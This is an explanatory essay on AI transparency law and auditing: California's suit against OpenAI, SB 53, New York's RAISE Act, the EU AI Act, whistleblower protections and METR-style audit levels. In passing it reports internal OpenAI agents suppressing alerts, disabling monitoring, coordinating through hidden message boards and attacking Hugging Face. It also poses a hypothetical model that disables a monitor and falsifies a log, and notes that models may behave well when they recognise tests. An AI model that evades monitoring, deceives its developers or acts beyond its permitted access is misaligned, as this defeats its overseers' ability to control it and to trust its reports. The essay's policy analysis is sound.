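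The cover of the complaint lists two laws, neither written for AI. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, which can include misleading the public about safety. The state's public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community shares. Bonta argues that the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting itself from a company's unsafe experiments.

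The deception and nuisance claims could affect disclosure differently. A company can reduce its exposure to a deception claim by promising less about safety, or by saying nothing. It can't avoid a nuisance claim that way, because that claim concerns the danger itself. Boone (2026) writes in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta also uses OpenAI's own disclosure against it, citing its October report that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Other companies may conclude that they should publish less.

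The fines could be small. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, so if a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the two defendants would owe $400,000 in total. The total could be far larger if the court counted each person OpenAI misled as a violation. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, and is seeking a court order to change how it tests models, which would probably matter more to the company than the fines.

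OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying agents that depart from the company's instructions or goals. He also said OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would keep doing so.

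The incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google support Pusateri's point that the problem is not unique to OpenAI, but that is not a defence against a claim that OpenAI misled people. OpenAI published far more about this attack than companies usually publish about a failure. The public has not seen the documents needed to judge whether OpenAI gave investigators what they were entitled to.

The two sides also disagree about how OpenAI learned of the loss of control. Bonta writes that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of it only after Hugging Face informed it. OpenAI's timeline dates its own alert to 19 July, a day before the two companies compared evidence. The timeline also includes the 27 June alert, when OpenAI staff identified the behaviour and let the test continue, which makes the dispute less important.

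Other states have demanded transparency from OpenAI. The company kept the experimental model for internal research, so nobody outside could have examined it beforehand. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* incorrectly describes the model as "released".

### Employees as a second channel

An employee can disclose a problem that their company has kept internal, but until 2024 OpenAI's exit agreements gave departing staff a strong reason to stay silent. That May, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that they had to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, or risk losing equity they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, said the equity at stake made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

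Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and it released former employees from the promise. But a threat like this can keep people quiet even if the company never carries it out. That July, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that his company had routinely put non-disparagement terms in severance agreements, though it had never tied them to vested equity. He said the company was removing these terms and would not enforce the old ones against anyone raising safety concerns.

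Company policies now give more protection to employees who raise concerns. In October 2024, OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns, which offers an anonymous hotline, forbids retaliation and recognises employees' right to report to government agencies. The same month, Anthropic updated its Responsible Scaling Policy to include an anonymous way to report breaches of it and a promise not to use non-disparagement terms to discourage anyone from raising safety concerns publicly.

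An internal channel works only if the person who receives a concern understands it and can act on it. OpenAI's staff noticed the agents' behaviour in May and June, but what they knew did not reach the leaders who handled the July incident. Access to information can also limit who speaks up. For example, Anthropic no longer gives all its staff the right to see its unredacted Risk Reports, so some may not know enough to object.

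Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has protected some employees of frontier developers from retaliation. The protection applies when they tell the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager that the company has broken the Act, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and report the concerns to directors and officers at least quarterly. An employee who wins a retaliation case can recover legal fees.

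This law goes further than most whistleblower laws because it covers some dangers that don't break any law. But it protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who found a problem would probably have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers suspected violations of law.

### When the danger breaks no law

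In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were not enough, because these focus on illegal activity and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked companies to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation, and not to punish those who went public after other routes had failed.

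SB 53 might not have protected an OpenAI engineer who saw the agents reach the internet in May 2026 and warned the attorney general, even if the engineer's job covered safety incidents. Unless the company had broken that law, the engineer would have needed reasonable cause to believe that its activities posed a danger on the scale of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. A few agents leaving one another notes might not have met that standard, although the same behaviour led to the attack on Hugging Face six weeks later.

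Other laws have similar gaps because their protections depend on a suspected violation of law. Federal law lets a worker disclose trade secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate such a violation. Employees of listed companies, which now include Anthropic, are protected if they report suspected securities fraud, so a worker who thinks the company has misled investors about a danger is safer than one who thinks it has accurately described a reckless plan. In the European Union, whistleblower protection has covered suspected breaches of the AI Act since August 2026 and sometimes extends to people who go to the press.

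The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a broader bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, would protect contractors as well as employees. It would cover reports that a company has failed to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company has not broken a law.

Companies can object that researchers disagree sharply about which experiments are dangerous, and that a broad right to disclose would let anyone who lost an internal argument reveal trade secrets. This is a reasonable objection to protecting every leak to a journalist, but a much weaker one to protecting confidential reports to an official, who can ask for evidence and hear the company's side. The official would still need the expertise to recognise a serious warning, and even that may not be enough. OpenAI's on-call staff had that expertise,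 but they looked at the agents' behaviour on 27 June and let the test continue.

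## Laws that require companies to disclose

Since August 2025, the European Union has required makers of general-purpose AI models to disclose certain information. California has had disclosure requirements since January 2026, and New York's start on 1 January 2027. Companies must now publish some of the documents they used to publish voluntarily, including safety frameworks and much of what goes into a system card, though they still write most of the content themselves.

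### Whom California's law covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If the developer intends to pass this threshold, the duties begin when training starts. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

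Most of the important duties, and all the fines for breaking the disclosure rules, apply only to large developers. A startup that trains a frontier model must publish a basic report when it releases the model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the Act sets no fine for ignoring these duties. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but few sales would also count as small.

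SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or evading control. A chatbot that encouraged hundreds of people to harm themselves in separate incidents would fall outside the definition.

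Before SB 53, California's legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms and to be able to shut down their models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 over concerns that it was too broad and not properly based on risk, according to *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025) by CCIA, a technology industry association. SB 53 requires companies to explain their precautions without specifying which ones to take.

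### One release under SB 53

Imagine a company called Alder, which had $900 million in revenue last year and is building a model called Alder 4. It plans to use 8 × 10²⁵ operations for pretraining and another 3 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning. The total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ passes the threshold, although neither stage does alone, so Alder is a large frontier developer from the first day of training.

Alder must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe Alder's approach to ten subjects, including setting thresholds for dangerous abilities, applying safeguards, using outside assessors and protecting unreleased weights. It must also cover the risks of internal deployment, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. Alder must review the framework at least once a year.

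In March, Alder's engineers start using the unfinished model to write training code. Alder does not have to announce this, but it must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that Alder chooses. The office must restrict them to staff who need them, and the public cannot obtain them under the state's public records law.

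In May, Alder lends the model to a testing firm, which does not count as deployment because the main purpose is evaluation. In June it starts selling access. By the day of the first sale it must publish a report that gives the release date, the supported languages, the types of output, the intended uses, any general restrictions on use, the company's website and a way to contact it. As a large developer, Alder must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how much outside evaluators were involved and what else it did to follow its framework. It can put all of this in a system card.

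The report doesn't have to include the model's size, the computing power used to train it, or how often it gives false answers. If no outside evaluator took part, Alder can comply by saying so.

Suppose the risk assessment explains exactly how Alder's software detects requests for help with dangerous viruses. Alder may redact that passage from the published version if this is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. This is better than the Seoul commitments, which let a company withhold information without telling anyone. But Alder does not have to send the full text to the state, so officials would normally see the redacted passage only if they had a reason to demand it.

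On 3 August, Alder's staff discover that the model disabled a monitoring program during routine internal work and falsified a log to hide it. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require harm: death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, death or injury after a loss of control, or harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. It excludes tests designed to provoke such deception, and applies only if the behaviour demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

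Alder must decide whether its incident meets that last condition. If it does, Alder has 15 days from discovery to tell the Office of Emergency Services, so the deadline is 18 August. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, Alder has 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police. But if Alder concludes that the falsified log did not materially increase catastrophic risk, it does not have to report the incident or explain why it didn't.

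In September, Alder relaxes its framework so that staff review the model's internal work monthly instead of weekly. If the change is material, SB 53 requires Alder to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The monthly schedule could therefore be in use for nearly a month before outsiders see it. The law does not require a list of every change, so a general justification might leave readers unaware of some of them, as many of the changelogs in Zhu's study did.

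Only the attorney general can sue for violations. A company can be fined up to $1 million each time it fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a materially false or misleading statement, or breaks its own framework. A false statement is not a violation if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. Anthropic took in $1 million in revenue about every 12 minutes in the first nine months of 2026. A company of that size would probably worry more about the bad publicity and the documents that might emerge in court than about the fine.

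### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a tougher bill in June 2025, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to narrow it. She objected in her signing memorandum to broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments in March 2026.

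The amended Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act closely follows SB 53 on which companies it covers and what they must publish. The biggest difference for developers is the deadline for reporting incidents, which is 72 hours instead of the 15 days under SB 53. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), the final deal dropped the outside audits and whistleblower protections from earlier drafts. Hochul's office put the new maximum fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

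New York also gave its Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, broad authority to write and enforce rules under the Act. California's incident reports go to an agency that mostly handles wildfires, earthquakes and other emergencies. A financial regulator has more experience reading confidential filings from reluctant companies, although it will still have to hire people who understand AI. The department's rulemaking power may matter more than either deadline, because it could require more detail without a new law.

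Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that New York share confidential safety reports with other states through a platform that financial regulators already use. States without their own AI law could then learn about risks from unreleased models. Sharing would also put the files in more places where they could be stolen.

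### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act covers far more models than the American laws. Providers of general-purpose models must prepare technical documentation, give businesses that build on the model enough information to use it properly, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. Providers of some free, open-source models are exempt from the first two duties. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

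Alder 4 would be well above that threshold, so Alder would have to notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting it or of learning that it would. Alder would also have to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, secure the model against theft, and report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

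The Act leaves the details to a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign has to show in some other way that it complies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral were among the first signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign.

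Under that chapter, Alder would write a safety framework and give it to the AI Office. By the time it released Alder 4, it would normally also submit a model report explaining why it considered the remaining risks acceptable. The deadline for a first incident report depends on what happened:

- two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights
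- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to someone's health or to fundamental rights, property or the environment.

Most of this information goes to officials. The AI Office can request the technical documentation, which covers details that companies rarely publish, such as computing power, energy use and the training process. The public is entitled to the summary of training data. Signatories also publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports, but only where necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive material.

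Unlike the EU, California requires large developers to publish summaries of their safety assessments but gives the state no routine access to the full versions. Readers may therefore learn more about a model's dangers from the disclosures California requires, and more about its training data from those the EU requires. Companies usually publish one system card worldwide, so Europeans can benefit from California's rule too.

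The EU AI Act requires companies that provide the underlying model to report serious incidents, but its definition of a serious incident refers to the malfunction of an AI system, meaning a finished product. A developer might argue that it therefore need not report a model misbehaving in its own laboratory. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that relying only on the literal definition could defeat the purpose of the duty, and that EU courts also consider a law's context and aims. This argument is persuasive, but a company that wanted to hide a serious incident would have good reason to challenge it in court.

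| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Close to California's | Any general-purpose model, with risk duties generally above 10²⁵ operations |
| Public receives | Safety framework and a report with each model | Close to California's | Training-data summary, and some safety summaries from Code signatories |
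| Authority receives | Summaries of internal-use risk and incident reports | Incident reports and other required filings | Notifications, documentation on request, incident reports, and frameworks and model reports from Code signatories |
| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours | No undue delay, or 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
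| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025 for duties, August 2026 for fines |

The fines differ by a factor of about a thousand for the largest companies. Three percent of Anthropic's revenue for just the first nine months of 2026 would be about $1 billion.

The Commission could not fine model providers during the first year, and it promised to work with Code signatories that were still implementing their commitments. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself, order a provider to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's investigations of large companies under its other digital laws have usually taken more than a year, so the first fine for an AI developer may not come soon.

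### Compliance in the first year

California's SB 53 has been in force for 11 months, and outsiders can check compliance with only some of it. Large developers publish frameworks and system cards. The cards that Anthropic and OpenAI issued in September include risk assessments, results and the work of outside testers, and they go well beyond the law's minimum. But both companies were publishing similar documents before the law took effect, so their cards are weak evidence of what it changed. Disclosures from companies that used to publish less would be better evidence of its effect.

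Nobody outside the state government and the companies knows how well the confidential reporting duties are working. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must report annually on the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must do the same for employees' reports. Both annual reports will contain only anonymised totals. If the office reports that it reviewed two incidents, readers will not know whether there were only two or companies decided that dozens of others did not have to be reported.

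The break-in at Hugging Face suggests that the second possibility is real. No death, injury or billion-dollar loss is publicly known to have followed, so the attack could count as a critical safety incident only under the fourth definition. OpenAI could argue that agents attacking an outside company were not deceiving their developer, or that they were taking part in a test of hacking ability. The state could answer that the test was not designed to elicit deception, and that the agents subverted OpenAI's controls by using hidden message boards. OpenAI later admitted that agents used internally had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. That conduct fits the definition better, though the company might dispute that catastrophic risk had materially increased.

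California's attorney general sued OpenAI under two older laws even though SB 53 was in force. One reason may be that SB 53 allows fines for breaking a published framework but not internal policies. The older laws may also allow larger penalties and a broader court order.

Ziosi and the other Carnegie writers list basic choices that California still has to make about the law, including which companies the policies should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident information. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

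SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to review the incident reports it receives, but does not authorise it to inspect a company, test a model or routinely compare a published document with the unredacted original. The Carnegie writers think California must strengthen its ability to carry out evaluations and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. One of them has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, and another has joined Anthropic, which the office oversees.

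In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, John Bailey calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. But a law can set a demanding goal without detailed rules. For example, it could require a company to show that a model is very unlikely to help a novice build a biological weapon, and leave the method to the company.

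### Companies still set the standard

SB 53 requires a company's framework to describe how the company "approaches" each subject, but doesn't require any particular level of safety. Suppose one company promises not to release a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, while a rival promises only to consider appropriate safeguards. If both release such a model, the first company has broken its framework and could be fined, but the rival may have complied with its own.

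Making promises enforceable gives companies a reason to promise less. If the attorney general can sue a company for breaking its commitments, the company's lawyers will prefer "may" to "must". Enforcement is still useful because a company can no longer quietly break a firm promise without legal risk. But the law could punish the most ambitious companies for narrowly missing their own standards while leaving the least ambitious alone.

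Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that no existing law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to adequately address the risks. This is a fair description of the American disclosure laws, but the EU's AI Act requires providers to mitigate systemic risks. Code signatories also agree not to proceed with a model if its risks are unacceptable, and they must consider the dangers of weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Each company proposes its own criteria for acceptable risk, but the AI Office can challenge them, a power that California's agencies lack.

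Newsom himself said that SB 53 "does a little, not enough", according to the same advocacy group. On 18 November 2026 he announced recommendations for a stronger law, set out in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They would have the state set baseline safety standards for all AI companies and expand incident reporting. Companies would also need verified plans for shutting down their models, similar to an idea in the bill he vetoed two years earlier. The recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts on them.

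### Can the government compel this speech?

American courts may strike down a disclosure requirement under the First Amendment, because it regulates a company's speech. The main test for AI is a challenge to another California law, AB 2013. Since January 2026, AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI available to Californians to publish a high-level summary of their training data, including its sources and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material.

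xAI sued in the last days of 2025. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, explains two of its arguments. The company contends that the law forces it to speak, and that it takes away the value of trade secrets, which are a form of property under the Fifth Amendment. IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* adds that xAI also relies on the Fourteenth Amendment.

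In a preliminary decision, federal judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win (PPC Land, *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, 2026). xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In July, CAIDP, an advocacy group that supports the law, wrote in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that it expected the court to rule later in the year. It also said that Anthropic and OpenAI were already working to comply.

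Whether a disclosure law survives a free-speech challenge may depend on how strictly the court examines it, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Under a lenient test from a 1985 Supreme Court case, a government can generally require a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about what it sells, if the requirement is reasonable and not unduly burdensome. Few laws pass the strictest test, which requires the government to show that it has a compelling reason for the law and has restricted speech as little as possible.

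A list of data sources looks fairly factual, but the risk assessments required by SB 53 are harder to classify as fact or opinion because a company has to judge how dangerous its product might be. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of two other California laws for compelling something closer to opinion. One required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. The other required online businesses to assess how their products might harm children and to give those assessments to the state in confidence. A disclosure law may therefore face the same objection even if companies report only to officials.

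California could defend SB 53 in court by pointing out that the law lets a company describe its own methods in its own words, allows it to redact trade secrets, and concerns physical dangers from its products rather than political controversies. If a court struck down one duty, the Act's severability clause is meant to preserve the others. The state could probably defend the requirements to list basic facts and report incidents more easily than a demand for the company's view of catastrophic risk.

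Not all free-speech advocates side with xAI. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which litigates for freedom of speech and the press, filed a brief supporting transparency. The brief, *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), argues that large developers control what people can learn about systems that shape the information they receive, and that disclosure helps people make informed decisions as consumers and citizens. The argument is strongest for facts that readers could use, and would be weaker for a law that required hundreds of pages of technical material, most of which few citizens would read.

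### Burden and boilerplate

Complying with several disclosure laws that have different forms and deadlines costs more than complying with one. For a large developer, however, SB 53 probably adds little compared with the cost of training a model, and the companies with the most obligations under it have revenue above $500 million. A company that has never assessed catastrophic risk would spend more, but much of that money would go to the assessment rather than the paperwork.

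As computing gets cheaper, the threshold could burden smaller companies that pass 10²⁶ operations with models that are no longer near the frontier. To address this, SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, from January 2027, whether to update the definitions. The legislature would then have to act, so the law could lag behind the technology by a year or more.

Mandatory reports may also become boilerplate. Lawyers tend to copy language that has not caused trouble before, and a framework full of phrases such as "industry best practices" could satisfy the law without helping anyone judge a risk. Publication at least makes weak wording easier to compare. If Alder gives a numerical threshold and its rival gives none, customers, journalists and regulators can ask why. This pressure will work only on companies that care what those people think. A regulator that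 could reject vague documents would be more effective. Among the American states, New York has the best chance of demanding more detail under its existing law because it has rulemaking power.

### Conflicting state rules

The states that have regulated frontier AI models have so far largely copied one another, although companies often complain that 50 states could write 50 incompatible laws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks in California, New York and Illinois, and in bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard everywhere. For example, a company that reports incidents within New York's 72-hour deadline would also meet California's usual 15-day deadline, though it would still need to report emergencies within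 24 hours.

The states have also prepared for a national law. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that California, New York and Illinois let developers meet certain state duties by complying with equivalent federal standards. In California this applies to incident reporting. The Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal rule at least as strict as the state's, and a developer can then declare that it will follow that rule instead. The developer avoids filing two sets of reports, but the state can still enforce the requirement because breaking the federal rule also violates SB 53.

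OpenAI wants Congress to replace the state laws. Its June 2026 blueprint, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) analyses, would write the main state requirements into federal law and bar states from regulating the same subject. This would give companies one set of rules, but it would also preserve a compromise that California's governor now considers inadequate, and states could not strengthen it if Congress failed to. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would similarly override state rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*.

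### The Senate's disclosure bill

A narrower federal proposal appeared on 24 September 2026. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reported that Democrats Chris Coons and Brian Schatz and Republicans Katie Britt and James Lankford were introducing a bill to set disclosure requirements for certain AI companies. The Federal Trade Commission would enforce the requirements.

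The commission can already act against a company that deceives consumers. Under a disclosure law, it could also pursue a company for failing to publish required information, without having to show that the omission misled anyone. It has lawyers and investigators who know how to examine corporate claims, but it would need technical staff to judge whether a report on a dangerous capability was complete. The president's influence over the commission could also make enforcement stricter or looser after an election, or make it depend on a company's relations with the White House.

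Eight days before the bill appeared, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Future of Life Institute asked Senate leaders for binding federal safety standards, set by the government instead of the companies. They argued that transparency would "continue to fall short" without such standards, and asked Congress to leave states free to go further. Even a narrow federal disclosure law would apply to companies in every state, but on its own it would not stop a company from accurately reporting a serious danger and releasing the model anyway.

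## How an outside audit works

Disclosure laws let companies withhold trade secrets and security details, and readers cannot tell how much the missing material matters. An outside auditor can examine that material in confidence and publish only a conclusion.

Anthropic, for example, blacked out five passages in its February 2026 report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would take harmful actions on its own. METR read all five for its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) and concluded that publishing them would have harmed Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk. It also found that Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little harm to itself.

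### From the contract to the final report

An audit begins with an agreement on which claims the auditor will check and which systems they will examine. A company usually runs many models and versions at once, so an auditor who looks only at the best-known product can miss a more dangerous model in use elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to assess the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. Apollo Research, which tests whether models secretly work against their developers, makes a similar case in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It argues that testing the finished model shortly before release is too late to catch harm from internal use and cannot show whether the company's monitoring covers every place the model runs.

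The auditor then needs access to internal material, which may include a copy of the model without safeguards, the model's written reasoning, training records, incident files and notes of meetings. To limit leaks, auditors can work in the company's offices or on computers it supplies, and the company can show the most sensitive material to only a few of them. If the company refuses a request without good reason, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

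The auditor should choose the test methods and record beforehand what result would count as a failure. The company should not keep the test questions or train its models on them. The auditor can also repeat some of the company's tests to see whether it gets the same results. Interviewing staff helps the auditor establish whether they follow the written procedures. For instance, if a policy requires the safety team to approve each release, the auditor can ask the team when it last refused and look for that refusal in the records.

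The company reads a draft of the review and can correct mistakes. In the Opus 4.6 review, METR dropped or softened several objections after Anthropic answered its questions. A company can also use this stage to bargain over the conclusions. METR made any bargaining easier to spot by publishing two reviews, one of the report Anthropic shared on 11 February and one of the revised report of 3 March. Readers can see that METR withdrew two significant objections and six minor ones between the two reviews, and can judge whether Anthropic's revisions justified this.

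Brundage and colleagues propose two versions of the final report. Directors, executives and in some cases regulators would get the full text. The public version would leave out secrets but state the audit's scope, the level of assurance, the conclusions, any reservations, and anything the auditor could not examine.

A new model, a looser filter, an extra tool for the model to use or a serious incident can each make an auditor's conclusion out of date. Brundage and colleagues want the finding to be automatically flagged or downgraded after such a change until someone has reviewed it. METR's second review of the year, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), covered Opus 4.6 and weaker models. By the time METR published it in May, Anthropic already had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, to which the review did not apply. Krywko (2026), in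 *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, also reports that AI systems are changing faster than the techniques for evaluating them.

### Four levels of assurance

Two auditors can reach the same conclusion from very different evidence. Brundage and colleagues defined four AI Assurance Levels in January 2026 to help readers tell such audits apart.

| Level | Time and rough cost | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | What the auditor can detect |
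|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of a model, with safeguards on and off, and a few internal documents | Most of the company's statements | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps in safeguards |
| 2: Moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Samples of logs and training data, computing records, past incidents, and staff in several departments | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving anyone | Sloppy practice in the areas examined, and selective reporting of test results |
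| 3: High | Years, several million dollars a year | All models, training data, decisions and relevant internal messages | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs |
| 4: Very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | All of the above, plus tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | That nobody has found a wholly new way to cheat | Deliberate deception, even by a company with great resources |

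Auditors mainly look for mistakes at the lower two levels, and also look for lies at the higher two. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

The lead author, Miles Brundage, runs AVERI, a nonprofit that campaigns for audits, and his co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which carry out outside assessments, so they have some interest in the demand for audits. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that AVERI raised $7.5 million, including from employees of AI companies. The cost figures warrant caution, and Brundage and colleagues themselves call them very uncertain. The distinction between what an auditor has seen and what the auditor has accepted on trust is useful despite their interest in audits.

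### One claim at each level

Suppose a company claims that its filter for biological-weapons requests runs on all internal use of its models.

At level 1, an auditor could send dangerous requests to the main internal model and confirm that the filter blocks them. But the auditor would have to take the company's word that staff had no other way to reach a model without the filter.

At level 2, the auditor could take a random sample of internal conversations and look for each one in the filter's records. If 2% of conversations had bypassed the filter, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them more than 99% of the time. But this works only if the log being sampled is complete. If a forgotten tool stored its conversations in a separate log that the company never supplied, a sample of any size would miss them. Interviews or computing records might reveal the tool, but the auditor could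 not count on it.

At level 3, the auditor could compare the filter's records with a full account of the computing power the company's models used. Unexplained use would point to a forgotten or hidden tool. Continuous monitoring would also raise an alert if an engineer later launched a new tool without the filter. The auditor would still have to assume that nobody had tampered with the monitoring.

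Level 4 relies much less on that assumption. Tamper-evident logs, checks on the chips and surprise inspections would make it very hard for a company to fake the records. An auditor could then vouch for the word "all" even if the company had a strong motive to lie, unless the cryptography had an unknown flaw.

Anthropic disclosed a gap of this kind in August. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reported that the gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with bioweapon filters, until April 2026. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company had not noticed it earlier. A level 1 auditor who asked whether the filters ran everywhere might well have received a sincere but wrong answer and passed it on. A level 2 auditor would have had a good chance of finding the gap if the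 sample included contractors.

### Why the top two levels were out of reach

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible. An audit costing several million dollars a year would take roughly an hour of Anthropic's revenue, so money is not the main obstacle.

The technology is a bigger problem. At level 3, auditors need a reliable account of all the company's computing power and cryptographic evidence of how it trained its models. At level 4, they also need ways to detect tampering inside chips. Audits also have to keep the company's model weights secret from the auditor and the auditor's test questions secret from the company. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a system that protects both, but only on small models that were not in commercial use.

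A level 3 audit also needs several qualified teams working for years, paid by someone other than the company. Brundage and colleagues thought level 3 might be ready by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027 if substantial investment began soon, but they were unsure about both dates.

### What outside assessors did in 2026

Brundage and colleagues count METR's work on Anthropic's sabotage reports among the first level 1 audits. That work began with *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), and METR's two reviews in the spring of 2026 followed the same approach. METR read Anthropic's argument, asked for more evidence and judged whether the conclusion followed. Because METR did not build its own case, it could more easily find a weak argument than a danger Anthropic had never considered.

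In the first review, METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible", though it found several of the supporting arguments weak. For example, the model might have behaved well in Anthropic's tests because it recognised them as tests. METR also recommended that Anthropic expand its monitoring of Claude Code from 10% to nearly 100% coverage.

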